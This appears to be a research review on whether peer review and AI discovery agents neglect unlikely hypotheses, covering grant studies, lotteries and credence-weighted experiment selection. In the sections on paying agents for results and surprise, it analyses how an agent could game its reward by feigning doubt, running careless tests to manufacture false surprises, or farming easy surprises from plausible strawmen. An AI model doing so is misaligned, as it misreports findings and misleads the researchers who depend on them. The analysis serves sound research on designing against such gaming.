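A much larger study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), found that novelty helps. It examined 103,164 funding cycles of the R01, the standard laboratory grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), between 1980 and 2015. Scientists can apply to renew an R01 when it ends, and about 45% of these cycles led to a renewal. The study measured risk in four ways, using the papers that each grant had produced. The table shows how much less often the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal than the safest tenth.

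| Measure of risk | What a high value means | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | The grant produced both hits and flops | −9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Its papers challenged earlier work instead of building on it | −11.1 |
| Pivoting | The scientist moved away from their own earlier topics | −6.9 |
| Standing out | The scientist studied topics that few colleagues studied | −4.0 |

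Grants whose papers were more novel, as measured by newer combinations of keywords, were renewed more often, and the increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. The conflict with the medical-school experiment may come from timing. Evaluators in that experiment judged untried ideas, whereas NIH panels judged scientists who could show what they had done with an earlier grant. Reviewers might hesitate over a novel idea before it is tried but reward it once it has produced papers.

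Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for the scientist's age, record, institution and field, but they describe their results as correlations, not causal effects. They also studied only grants that had been funded the first time, so they think the full penalty for risk is probably larger. In a revised summary of the study, they report that the penalty was larger for new investigators.

Panels can be right to penalize risk, since some risky projects are bad. One sign that they penalize it too much is that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that patents cited more often, as one would expect if risky projects had to meet a higher standard. But this pattern reversed for the measure based on hits and flops once the study controlled for how productive the first cycle had been.

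Neither study measured how likely reviewers thought a hypothesis was to be true, and novelty is a poor proxy for that. A survey of a newly discovered microbe is novel but nobody doubts that it will find something, whereas another cold-fusion experiment in 1995 would have been very unlikely to succeed but not novel. Even if reviewers were shown to give unlikely hypotheses low scores, they might be objecting to the method or the cost. According to Boudreau and colleagues, an earlier version of the medical-school study found that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the novelty penalty. The two studies therefore support the general worry that reviewers are conservative more than the specific claim that they mark down hypotheses they think are unlikely.

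### Novel papers take longer to find readers

Citations are one way to measure the later success of novel research. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined about a million research articles published in 2001. They counted an article as novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairings of journals from distant fields.

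Highly novel articles were more likely than others to become one of the most cited 1% in their field, but their citation counts also varied more. However, Wang and colleagues found that novel articles were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years after publication, and that they tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected.

A funder that judges scientists by recent citations would therefore undervalue novel work, even if it had no prejudice against novelty. A designer could make the same mistake by training an agent on citations or on reviewers' early reactions. A reward for separating hypotheses avoids this delay because the agent receives it as soon as the result is in. But citations measure how much attention an article gets, not whether it is correct, and the sample contains only funded and published work, so we can't use it to estimate how many of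 the rejected ideas would have succeeded.

### After a leading scientist dies

Reviewers influence research before anyone submits a proposal, because scientists avoid projects that they expect powerful colleagues to reject. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for evidence of this by comparing specialities in which an eminent life scientist had died early with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. An early death comes closer to an experiment than a retirement would, because its timing has little to do with the state of the field.

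The working-paper version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues covers the deaths of 452 scientists. After a scientist died, former collaborators published much less in the speciality, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more on average. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. According to an NBER summary, they often used ideas from other areas to tackle the field's mainstream questions.

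This is good evidence that an eminent scientist's presence keeps some outsiders away. It doesn't show that the outsiders' hypotheses were unlikely, or that the dead scientist's were wrong. The 8.6% increase is also modest, so most outsiders who stayed away must have had other reasons. Deaths like these reduce an incumbent's influence over a field, and an AI laboratory has no equivalent unless its designer occasionally replaces the model that assigns the credences.

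### Longer grants that tolerate failure

A funder can also change which projects scientists attempt by altering the terms of its grants. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funded people instead of specific projects, gave them more time and tolerated early failure. NIH grants had shorter review cycles, deliverables agreed in advance and less forgiving renewal rules.

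The study mainly compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. It weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI group and followed changes in each scientist's output over time. It estimated that HHMI support increased the number of articles by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most cited 1%. HHMI investigators also moved into new topics and published more articles that were cited less than anything they had published before. The increase in poorly cited articles is easier to explain by greater risk-taking than by HHMI merely having picked people who were about to do well.

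However, HHMI chose its investigators for their promise, and weighting can't fully correct for what its selectors knew. The critic who writes the blog Nintil thinks the effect may be too large to be true and doubts that a programme for a small elite would work as well for everyone. The comparison also can't separate the effect of tolerating failure from that of longer funding or greater freedom. For an agent, the closest equivalent would be a budget for a series of tests that it keeps even if the early results are negative. With such a budget, the agent would test N only if it already wanted to.

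### Review before and after the work

Most scientists face reviewers twice, when they apply for funding and again when they try to publish. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, show mathematically that the two kinds of review favour different questions, even if reviewers are rational and have no prejudice against novelty. In their model, a result is valuable if it changes what people believe. Reviewers of a proposal must estimate that change using their own credences, so a question looks valuable to them if they consider it open. A scientist who expects to be judged on the finished work estimates the change using her own credences, so she can benefit from testing a hypothesis that she believes and others doubt.

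Gross and Bergstrom measure the change with the Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts. With two hypotheses, the value of a result to a reader is the square of the change in the reader's credence. Suppose that reviewers give N a credence of 1% and that Test 2 is free of error. If N is true, their credence rises from 0.01 to 1, and the result is worth 0.99² = 0.98. If N is false, it is worth only 0.01² = 0.0001. Before the test, the reviewers expect a value of

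0.01 × 0.9801 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0099.

This equals the pairwise reward for Test 2 because, for a credence r and an error-free test, the formula always simplifies to r(1 − r), the product of the two credences. Credence weighting therefore treats N as a panel of reviewers would if they judged the proposal by how much they expected to learn.

Now suppose that a biochemist has good reasons of her own to give N a credence of 30%. If her payment depends on how much the finished result changes the reviewers' minds, she expects

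0.3 × 0.9801 + 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.294.

A question that everyone considers 50-50 would bring her a reward of 0.25, so she would rather test N. The table applies the same model to tests that can give wrong results.

| Who judges the test | Value of testing N | Value of testing an evenly open question |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, in advance | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Biochemist paid on results, no errors | 0.294 | 0.25 |
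| Biochemist paid on results, 1% error rate | 0.073 | 0.24 |
| Biochemist paid on results, 10% error rate | 0.002 | 0.16 |

The biochemist's advantage disappears when the test is noisy. With a 10% error rate, a positive result moves the reviewers only from 1% to 8.3%, because they suspect a fluke. Gross and Bergstrom found the same thing in their example, where scientists avoided questions that the community considered nearly settled, no matter how strongly they disagreed with that view. If the biochemist could instead run the noisy test four times and be paid at the end for the total change in the reviewers' belief, testing N would be worth about 0.20 to her, roughly a hundred times as much as a single run.

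The value reviewers assign to a proposal also depends on whose beliefs they consider. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a decisive test for life on Mars in a community where 70% are sure there is none and 30% are sure there is. Nobody expects to learn anything from the test, so reviewers who consider only their own beliefs value it at 0. Reviewers who consider what their colleagues would learn value it at 0.3 if they are sure there is no life and 0.7 if they are sure there is, which averages to 0.42 across the community.

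If tests are error-free, learning is measured by the Brier score, and r is the average credence, reviewers who consider their own learning give an average value of r(1 − r) minus the variance of credences across the community, while those who consider everyone's learning give r(1 − r) plus that variance. With an average credence of 1% in N, asking about others can at most double the value, from 0.0099 to 0.0198. Asking about others makes no difference for fifty copies of one agent, because their credences don't vary.

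Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming that all questions matter equally and that scientists don't compete for a limited number of grants. They point out that a credible treatment for a pandemic disease can deserve a test even if most experts expect it to fail. But their account fits what some scientists say about themselves. They cite a survey of researchers who had received rapid grants for work on COVID-19, in which 78% said that steady funding without constraints would change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others consider unlikely. If applicants hold such ideas back, studies of submitted proposals underestimate how much unlikely hypotheses are neglected.

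### What paying an agent on results would do

A designer could reward an agent the same way, by the square of the change that its results cause in a fixed set of credences. The agent would then earn almost nothing for refuting a strawman. If the strawman had a credence of one in a million, the agent would earn a trillionth for refuting it and close to 1 for showing that it was true. The agent would have no reason to invent absurd hypotheses unless it expected some of them to be true.

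However, rewarding results would give N extra support only if the agent knew something that the fixed credences left out. If the agent also gave N a credence of 1%, its expected reward would still be 0.0099. It would usually receive 0.0001, and about once in a hundred tests it would receive 0.98. A human scientist could hardly build a career on such rare successes. An agent doesn't need a salary, but it may learn slowly when large rewards are so rare.

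As with credence weighting, the credences that determine the reward would need an outside check. Otherwise the agent could claim to doubt a hypothesis it considered likely and collect a large reward for "discovering" it. The agent's private credences would not need checking, because acting on bad ones would only reduce its own reward.

Payment on results also creates a motive to produce false surprises. Suppose reviewers believe a test of N has a 1% error rate, but the agent runs it carelessly and the true rate is 10%. Most of its positive results are then false, yet each one raises the reviewers' credence in N from 1% to 50%. The careless agent can expect about 0.026 per test, more than five times what it would earn by working carefully. Journals face a similar problem with scientists who search their data for striking results. Some now accept studies based on their design, before anyone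 knows the outcome, but Gross and Bergstrom warn that this brings back the caution of advance review. An agent paid on results would need to have its findings confirmed by independent replications before it was paid.

### Lotteries behind a quality threshold

Some funders use a partial lottery. Reviewers first reject proposals they consider too weak, and some or all of the rest enter a random draw. Every proposal in the draw has the same chance of being funded, whatever reviewers think of its prospects.

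Funders differ in how much they leave to chance. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, in its Experiment! programme for unconventional ideas, let a jury choose some projects and drew others by lot from the remaining proposals that met its standard. This is close to a literal mixture, with part of the money allocated by expert judgement and part spread evenly. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots mainly to choose between proposals near the funding line that are too similar to rank. This would help N only if reviewers already rated it almost highly enough to fund.

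The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, goes further with its small grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and a lottery then chooses among those that pass. The British Academy reports that about 60% have passed in each round. Applications rose by about 70% after the lottery began, from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round covered by its early-2025 report. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported a wider range of institutions and ethnic backgrounds among the winners. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) adds that rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily.

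These figures compare rounds before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the increase. They also describe the applicants and winners, not the research. A more varied group of researchers may well propose more varied ideas, but the figures don't show that the lottery funded more unlikely hypotheses or that more of them proved true.

A lottery also can't help a proposal that fails the quality threshold. In the medical-school experiment, differences between proposals accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, which implies that the proposals' underlying quality scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points. A penalty of 2.67 points would put an otherwise average proposal two standard deviations below the mean, far below a threshold that 60% pass. A penalty of 0.25 points, the estimate without controls, would leave it just above the threshold.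 So the lottery might do nothing for the most novel proposals or might give them the same chance as everyone else, depending on which estimate is more accurate.

If the number of grants and the share of applications that qualify stay the same, the rise from 600 applications to 1,100 also lowers each qualifying applicant's chance of a grant by 45%. The time it takes to write a proposal limits how many applications people submit. A designer could impose a similar limit on an agent by penalizing it for each hypothesis it enters.

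Despite these weaknesses, awarding a fixed share of funding by lottery has a practical advantage over leaving exceptions to someone's discretion, because it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to defend an unlikely project. From 1990 to 2006 the US National Science Foundation let its staff award small exploratory grants without outside review. The Good Science Project argues from that programme's history that staff may hesitate to use such authority even when official policy tells them to.

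## How AI discovery systems choose which hypotheses to test

An AI discovery system applies its selection rule every time, whereas a funder's staff may hesitate to back an unlikely project. Anyone who can read the rule can work out how much weight it gives an unlikely hypothesis. The rules of recent systems differ a good deal. One weights hypotheses by how well they have fitted the data so far, another appears to treat every listed hypothesis alike, and a third rewards results that overturn a language model's earlier estimate of whether a hypothesis is true. A system can also exclude a hypothesis before any weighting, by deleting it from the list or never proposing it.

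### A weighted pool of models

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system whose first test resembles the enzyme example. The system has to work out the equation for the speed of a simulated enzyme reaction from at most 25 measurements. A language model proposes candidate equations. Ordinary numerical code then fits each equation to the data, updates the credence in it by Bayes' rule and picks the next experiment.

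By default, every equation starts with the same credence, so a hypothesis loses no credence for being new. In a pool of 24, the largest that Murphy allows in this test, N and A would both start at about 4%. After that, an equation's credence depends on how well it fits and how many adjustable numbers it has. The penalty for a poor fit grows quickly with more measurements. If an equation's total squared error is twice the leader's, its credence relative to the leader's falls 16-fold after 8 measurements and nearly 5,800-fold after 25. An unlikely hypothesis in this system is therefore one that has fitted badly so far. It could still describe a true mechanism if the language model left one factor out of the equation.

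Equal starting credences also give a mechanism proposed in six variants six times the initial credence of a mechanism proposed once, because the system removes exact duplicates but doesn't merge equations that make similar predictions. The system can't include strawman hypotheses about the label on the tube, though, because its equations use only the seven quantities that the agent controls, such as concentrations, temperature and acidity.

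Murphy wants the experiment with the highest expected information gain but computes an approximation to it. For a single measured result, the approximation is

score(e) = Σ p_m (μ_m − μ̄)² / σ², summed over all models m.

Here p_m is the credence in model m, μ_m is the result it predicts, μ̄ is the credence-weighted average of all the predictions, and σ is the measurement noise. A little algebra turns this into a sum over pairs:

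score(e) = Σ p_i p_j (μ_i − μ_j)² / σ², summed over all pairs of models i and j.

This is the pairwise credence-weighted reward, with the squared distance between predictions as D. Like Box and Hill's criterion, it has no upper limit.

Because the approximate score has no upper limit, the agent can end up testing N sooner. Suppose A, B and N have credences of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. In Test 1, B's prediction lies one standard deviation from the other two, and in Test 2, N's prediction lies ten away. Test 1 scores 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.24 and Test 2 scores 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99, so the agent runs Test 2 first. The exact information gain would put Test 1 first, with about 0.1 nats against 0.056 for Test 2. The approximation therefore favours unlikely hypotheses whose predictions lie many standard deviations from the others. This need not be a very large difference, since ten standard deviations is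 30% with the 3% noise that Murphy assumes when fitting these equations. But an absurd equation's prediction can lie much further away, and the approximation favours that equation too.

### What pruning removes

After each update, the system keeps only the equations with the highest credence. In the enzyme test, it normally keeps up to 24, but it keeps only six once the top equation has more than 90% of the credence and a typical error of 5% or less. Murphy acknowledges that this pruning can discard an equation that would have become useful later, and the pruning step never restores discarded equations.

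Suppose the leading version of A holds 92% of the credence, five other versions hold 1.4% each, and N holds 1%. N ranks seventh, so the system deletes it. No selection weight can then protect N, because all three corrections apply only to hypotheses on the list.

Applying the corrections before pruning would not help much more. N would still rank seventh under the mixture and the tempered prior. Under the floor, it would tie with the five minor versions of A, and an arbitrary rule would determine which of the six to drop.

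N can return if the language model proposes it again, but the system asks for new equations only when the leading equation predicts badly. This safeguard worked in one run that Murphy illustrates. The pool shrank from 14 equations to 6 after eight measurements. At the fifteenth measurement, the fit was poor, so the system requested more equations. Three new equations replaced three old ones, and one of the new equations sharply reduced the error.

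It works less well for N, because A and N agree on every test that the agent has run. A keeps predicting correctly, so no poor fit prompts a request for alternatives. Even a lucky run of Test 2 might not prompt one, because the check that Murphy describes uses the median error over all the measurements, and one very wrong prediction among ten barely changes the median. Murphy notes that the median limits the influence of outliers but can delay new proposals after a single informative failure.

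A designer could archive the deleted equations and rescore them whenever new data arrive. This would take computing time but no experiments. It would bring N back after a positive result on Test 2, but it would not give the agent a reason to run Test 2. N would need a reserved place in the pool for that.

### Disagreement without credences

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) chooses experiments only by how much candidate mechanisms disagree. A small language model suggests many candidates, and the system groups them into families. A larger model then writes a main hypothesis, some alternatives and a list of conditions worth exploring. While confidence in the leading mechanism is low, the system runs the experiment whose result the candidates disagree about most. Kabra and colleagues describe no credence weights in this step, so an unlikely candidate on the list seems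 to count as much as a likely one.

N's low credence can still make it unlikely to get onto the list. The small model suggests mechanisms until the mix of families stops changing. If it suggests N's family 1% of the time, 40 suggestions will leave that family out in about two runs out of three, and by then the mix may already look stable.

Once the system is confident enough in the leading mechanism, it also stops comparing mechanisms and runs experiments to refine the leader. It measures confidence by refitting the leader to random resamples of the data and checking whether the results agree. If the data don't distinguish A from N, every refit can still favour A, and confidence will then be high even though there is no evidence against N. The system then spends its budget refining A.

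Despite these gaps, choosing experiments by disagreement beat the other approaches in Kabra and colleagues' tests. LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the exact form of the equation in 67.6% of tasks on NewtonBench, a set of altered physical laws, and in 35.1% of 57 enzyme tasks. It also needed only a fifth to a half as many experiments as the strongest competing methods.

Murphy's system later had lower prediction errors than LLM-AutoSciLab on the enzyme tasks with the same number of measurements. The two systems also propose and fit equations differently, so this result doesn't show that weighting by credence is better than ignoring it. The comparison covers only 115 of 171 attempted runs, because Murphy left out those in which a version of LLM-AutoSciLab had no usable score at some budget. The score is the error on new experiments, which can be low even when the equation is wrong. In one of Murphy's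 examples, the system added three unnecessary factors to the true equation and still passed.

Neither method helps if no available experiment can separate the hypotheses, as with beta decay before Lee and Yang. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, point out that systems of this kind assume the next experiment can settle the question. Their agent first calculates whether any experiment of the current type could determine the unknown quantities in its model. In two worlds of DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds, they found that full marks for explanation required a distinction that no permitted experiment could make. All 15 attempts that predicted the motion accurately in those two worlds failed on explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds without the problem. The calculation mostly concerns unknown numbers within one model, but a designer could similarly check whether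 any experiment can separate A from N before giving N extra weight.

### Paying for surprise

A system can run a test and then measure how much the result changed someone's beliefs, instead of estimating in advance what the test will reveal. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model's beliefs. Its system receives a dataset but no question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data and reads the result.

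To measure belief, the system asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the outcome and then with it. If k₁ of the first answers and k₂ of the second are "true", the beliefs are

prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂).

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability. It has two parameters, and its mean is the first divided by their sum. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, and it is largest when the outcome overturns a firm belief.

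The search, however, gets a reward of 1 if the mean belief crosses 50% and 0 if it does not, regardless of the size of the surprise. The table shows the calculation for ten answers before and ten after, a number chosen for illustration.

| "True" before | "True" after | Final mean belief | Bayesian surprise | Search reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.5 nats | 1 |
| 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 4.1 nats | 1 |
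| 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.45 | 4.7 nats | 0 |

The reward for a nearly open question is the same as for a dramatic reversal, while the most surprising result in the table receives no reward. Because the posterior combines both rounds of answers, its mean reaches 50% only if at least n answers are "true". If the model rejected a hypothesis every time beforehand, it must answer "true" every time afterwards for the mean to reach 50%.

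So the rule does little to encourage testing N. If the model is well calibrated, a hypothesis with 1% credence can earn the reward for proving true in about one of every hundred tests, and one with 40% credence in about 40. This matches the earlier finding that review after results favours an unlikely hypothesis only when the person choosing the test knows something the judge does not.

The system's one defence against neglect is a bonus for rarely visited lines of research. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on earlier results, and chooses where to continue by adding the bonus to each branch's average reward. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a branch with one visit gets ten times the bonus of a branch with 100. This protects neglected lines regardless of their credence, but only after the model has proposed a hypothesis that starts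 them.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than competing search methods that used the same language model, GPT-4o, and the same reward. In a human review of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the system's surprises also surprised experts in the field.

### Surprises that were not new

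The 2025 system compares each result with the model's initial belief, even after hundreds of tests. A finding that follows from earlier ones can therefore count as a surprise again. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. Before asking for the model's belief in a hypothesis, they showed it the 25 most similar earlier findings. They also redefined a surprise as a shift in belief of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, dropping the requirement that the belief cross 50%.

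In runs of 200 hypotheses, the number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53, a net drop of roughly 37%. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier findings sometimes misled the model and created new surprises, equal to 16% of the original number. Human experts found a somewhat smaller problem, judging that earlier discoveries were already quite informative about 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

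Agarwal and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of rewarding only the surprises that remained, but the system found almost exactly as many of them as before. This is probably because the reward affects only which branch of the tree the system visits. Once there, the system picks at random from hypotheses the model has already written.

The revised system skips a candidate hypothesis if seeing the earlier findings shifts the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, and it prefers candidates that least resemble what it has already tested. Together, these changes raised the yield of genuine surprises by an average of 31% across five datasets. Part of the gain may come from the filter and the measure of success relying on the same kind of updated belief.

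Floors, tempered priors and mixtures may change very little if a designer puts them into a reward but something else picks the hypotheses. The designer needs to apply them at the point where the agent picks what to test.

The new filter can also exclude N. Suppose an earlier finding raises the model's credence in N from 1% to 30%. Under the pairwise reward, a test that separates N from everything else would become 21 times as valuable, because the model is now much less certain whether N is true. The filter would skip N, however, because its credence shifted by 0.29, and the system treats a shift above 0.2 as a sign that the answer is no longer surprising. The preference for unfamiliar candidates might help N before that happens, but it would also help an explanation based on the ink on a label, which resembles nothing else on the list.

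### Strawmen that sound plausible

An agent rewarded for surprise gains nothing by refuting absurd hypotheses. A model that gave the label stories low credence before the test still gives them low credence afterwards. The agent can instead gain reward by testing strawmen that sound right but are easy to refute.

A large dataset can contain many relationships that the model expects but the data don't support. Suppose a survey has a hundred pairs of variables that ought to be related, and the model believes in 80 of the relationships but the data support only half of those. Testing all 80 would produce 40 surprises, most of them uninteresting. A calibrated model would be harder to exploit for surprises, because claims it considers 90% likely would fail only one time in ten.

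A system can also collect easy rewards by testing variations on a hypothesis that has already produced a surprising result. If a result about all patients counted as surprising, the same result for men, for women and for patients over 60 may count again. The 37% drop suggests that the 2025 system collected many rewards of roughly this kind, although nobody had trained its language model to seek them. Its tree search sent more tests to branches that had already produced rewards.

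Updating the model's beliefs after each finding limits variations on the same claim, but it does less to limit unrelated plausible claims. A designer could test a random sample of the claims the model endorses to check whether its credences are too high.

### How far to trust the credences

All of these rules depend on credences or substitutes for them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models update credences correctly in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. In one test, a model had to use a series of experiments to identify a protein class in an invented world. The names were fictional, so the model could not rely on memory, and the researchers could compute the correct credences exactly or approximate them closely.

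Models that answered without reasoning first generally violated Bayes' rule. Recent models that reasoned before answering calculated the exact credences when a formula was available, and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also came close to the right credences in cases that no formula covers.

Filbry and colleagues' measure of error suits the problem of neglect because it penalises a model more for discarding a hypothesis that could still be true than for keeping one that is almost certainly false. If the correct credence in N is 1% and the model assigns one in a million, the error is about 0.08 nats. If the two values are swapped, the error is about 0.01 nats.

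However, the experimenters gave the model its starting credences. The results show that a model can reach the right posterior when given the right prior, but not that it would choose a sensible prior for N itself. An agent can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still neglect N because its prior for N was one in a million.

Agents also don't always do unprompted what they can do when asked. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution. They then had a language model label each step in a sample of the runs (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 53% it made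 a claim without testing it. The agent revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26% of the sampled runs.

Some runs may have contained nothing to refute, so that last figure isn't the rate at which agents respond to refutation. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, all older than the best ones available now. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling. Even so, 68% is high enough to matter for N. A floor may get Test 2 run, but that won't help if the agent ignores the result.

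Asking agents explicitly for credences seems to help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) compares an ordinary planning agent with one that must record a credence for each hypothesis before and after seeing the evidence. The ordinary agent moved between hypotheses and tests without stating a belief and revising it. The recording agent cited a particular piece of evidence for every change of belief. Yu and colleagues list several other recent systems that keep such records. Designers need these records to audit an agent's credences, though recording a credence doesn't make it right.

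In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose batches of experiments on seven problems, such as improving a protein or a catalyst. The models changed their beliefs too much when data arrived, especially after the first batch. This is almost the opposite of the other study's finding that agents ignored evidence. Both findings may be right, because Akke and colleagues showed the model all earlier results at every step, whereas the agents in the other study had to carry evidence through a long series of actions.

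The models overreacted, but they still chose candidates close to those they had already tried, although 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring. Removing the list of earlier results from the prompt restored exploration. An agent that doesn't prefer A can therefore still neglect N if all the information it is given concerns A.

Letting code choose the experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten models five experiments each to find which of 20 catalytic mechanisms, including inhibition by the product and decay of the catalyst, governed a simulated reaction. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat both a fixed plan that spread the experiments over the possible conditions and a standard optimisation method that chose later experiments based on earlier results. A program that chose experiments by their approximate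 expected information gain did better still. Such a program also has a definite place where the designer can add selection weights.

### Neglect shared between agents

Running fifty agents protects against one agent's mistake only if the others don't make the same mistake. Several results suggest that agents built on the same model, and sometimes on different models, are quite similar.

In the experiments by Ríos-García and colleagues, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the software that handles the models' prompts and tools accounted for 1.5%. Giving fifty copies of a model different instructions may therefore produce less variety than a designer hopes. The three models also organised their reasoning in much the same way, although some were far more capable than others.

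The clearest example of shared neglect comes from Akke and colleagues. In one chemical problem, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, models from different companies, consistently avoided the best ligand, a molecule that tunes the behaviour of a metal catalyst. They did so with and without reasoning, and even with advice from a statistical tool. A laboratory that ran 50 agents on either model, or 25 on each, could easily have missed that ligand. This is one ligand in one dataset, so it shows that shared neglect can happen, but not how common it is.

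ARIA tested its agent Albert in five virtual worlds whose laws contradict those on Earth, so any model trained on ordinary science should have rated the true rules unlikely. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. The ecology, physics and genetics worlds had rules that no model found. The models may all have tended not to consider those rules, or the rules may just have been hard to detect. ARIA says it is unsure whether models are unable to propose hypotheses that go "against the canon". Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, based on an evaluation that involved working scientists.

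Models differ in some respects. In Cang's search for a hidden peak, one model looked in the right place far more often than the other, so mixing models would have helped.

None of these studies directly measures how often copies of one model overlook the same true hypothesis. A simple way to measure this would be to count the problems in which two copies both leave the true explanation off their lists. Suppose each copy omits it in 30% of problems. Both would omit it in 9% of problems if their errors were independent, and in 30% if they always failed on the same problems. Repeating the count with two different models would show how much variety a second model adds.

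### The comparison nobody here has made

No work reviewed here compares credence floors, tempered priors and uniform mixtures in an agent that can invent strawmen. Murphy's uniform prior comes closest to a correction, but it sets the starting credences themselves, and data soon outweigh it. Kuroki and colleagues fixed the list of mechanisms, so an agent could not add strawmen. AutoDiscovery lets the model write its own hypotheses but doesn't weight them by credence. The figures for the three corrections therefore rest on arithmetic and on theorems about other problems.

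Existing benchmarks could support such a comparison. The enzyme tasks that Kabra and colleagues built include distractors, which are quantities that the agent can vary but that have no effect on the reaction. A claim that the rate depends on a distractor is easy to write and easy to refute. An experimenter could give the true mechanism a starting credence of 1%, let the agent add its own hypotheses, and reward it under each weighting rule in turn. The experimenter would then measure how often the agent found the truth and how much of its budget it spent refuting hypotheses it had added.

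Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 60% one would take about 390 runs per rule, or about 1,600 in total for the three corrections and plain credence weighting. That is far fewer than the 25,000 runs in the study of ignored evidence. The agent would also need to be trained on the reward, or at least told clearly how it works, because otherwise it would have no incentive to write strawmen.
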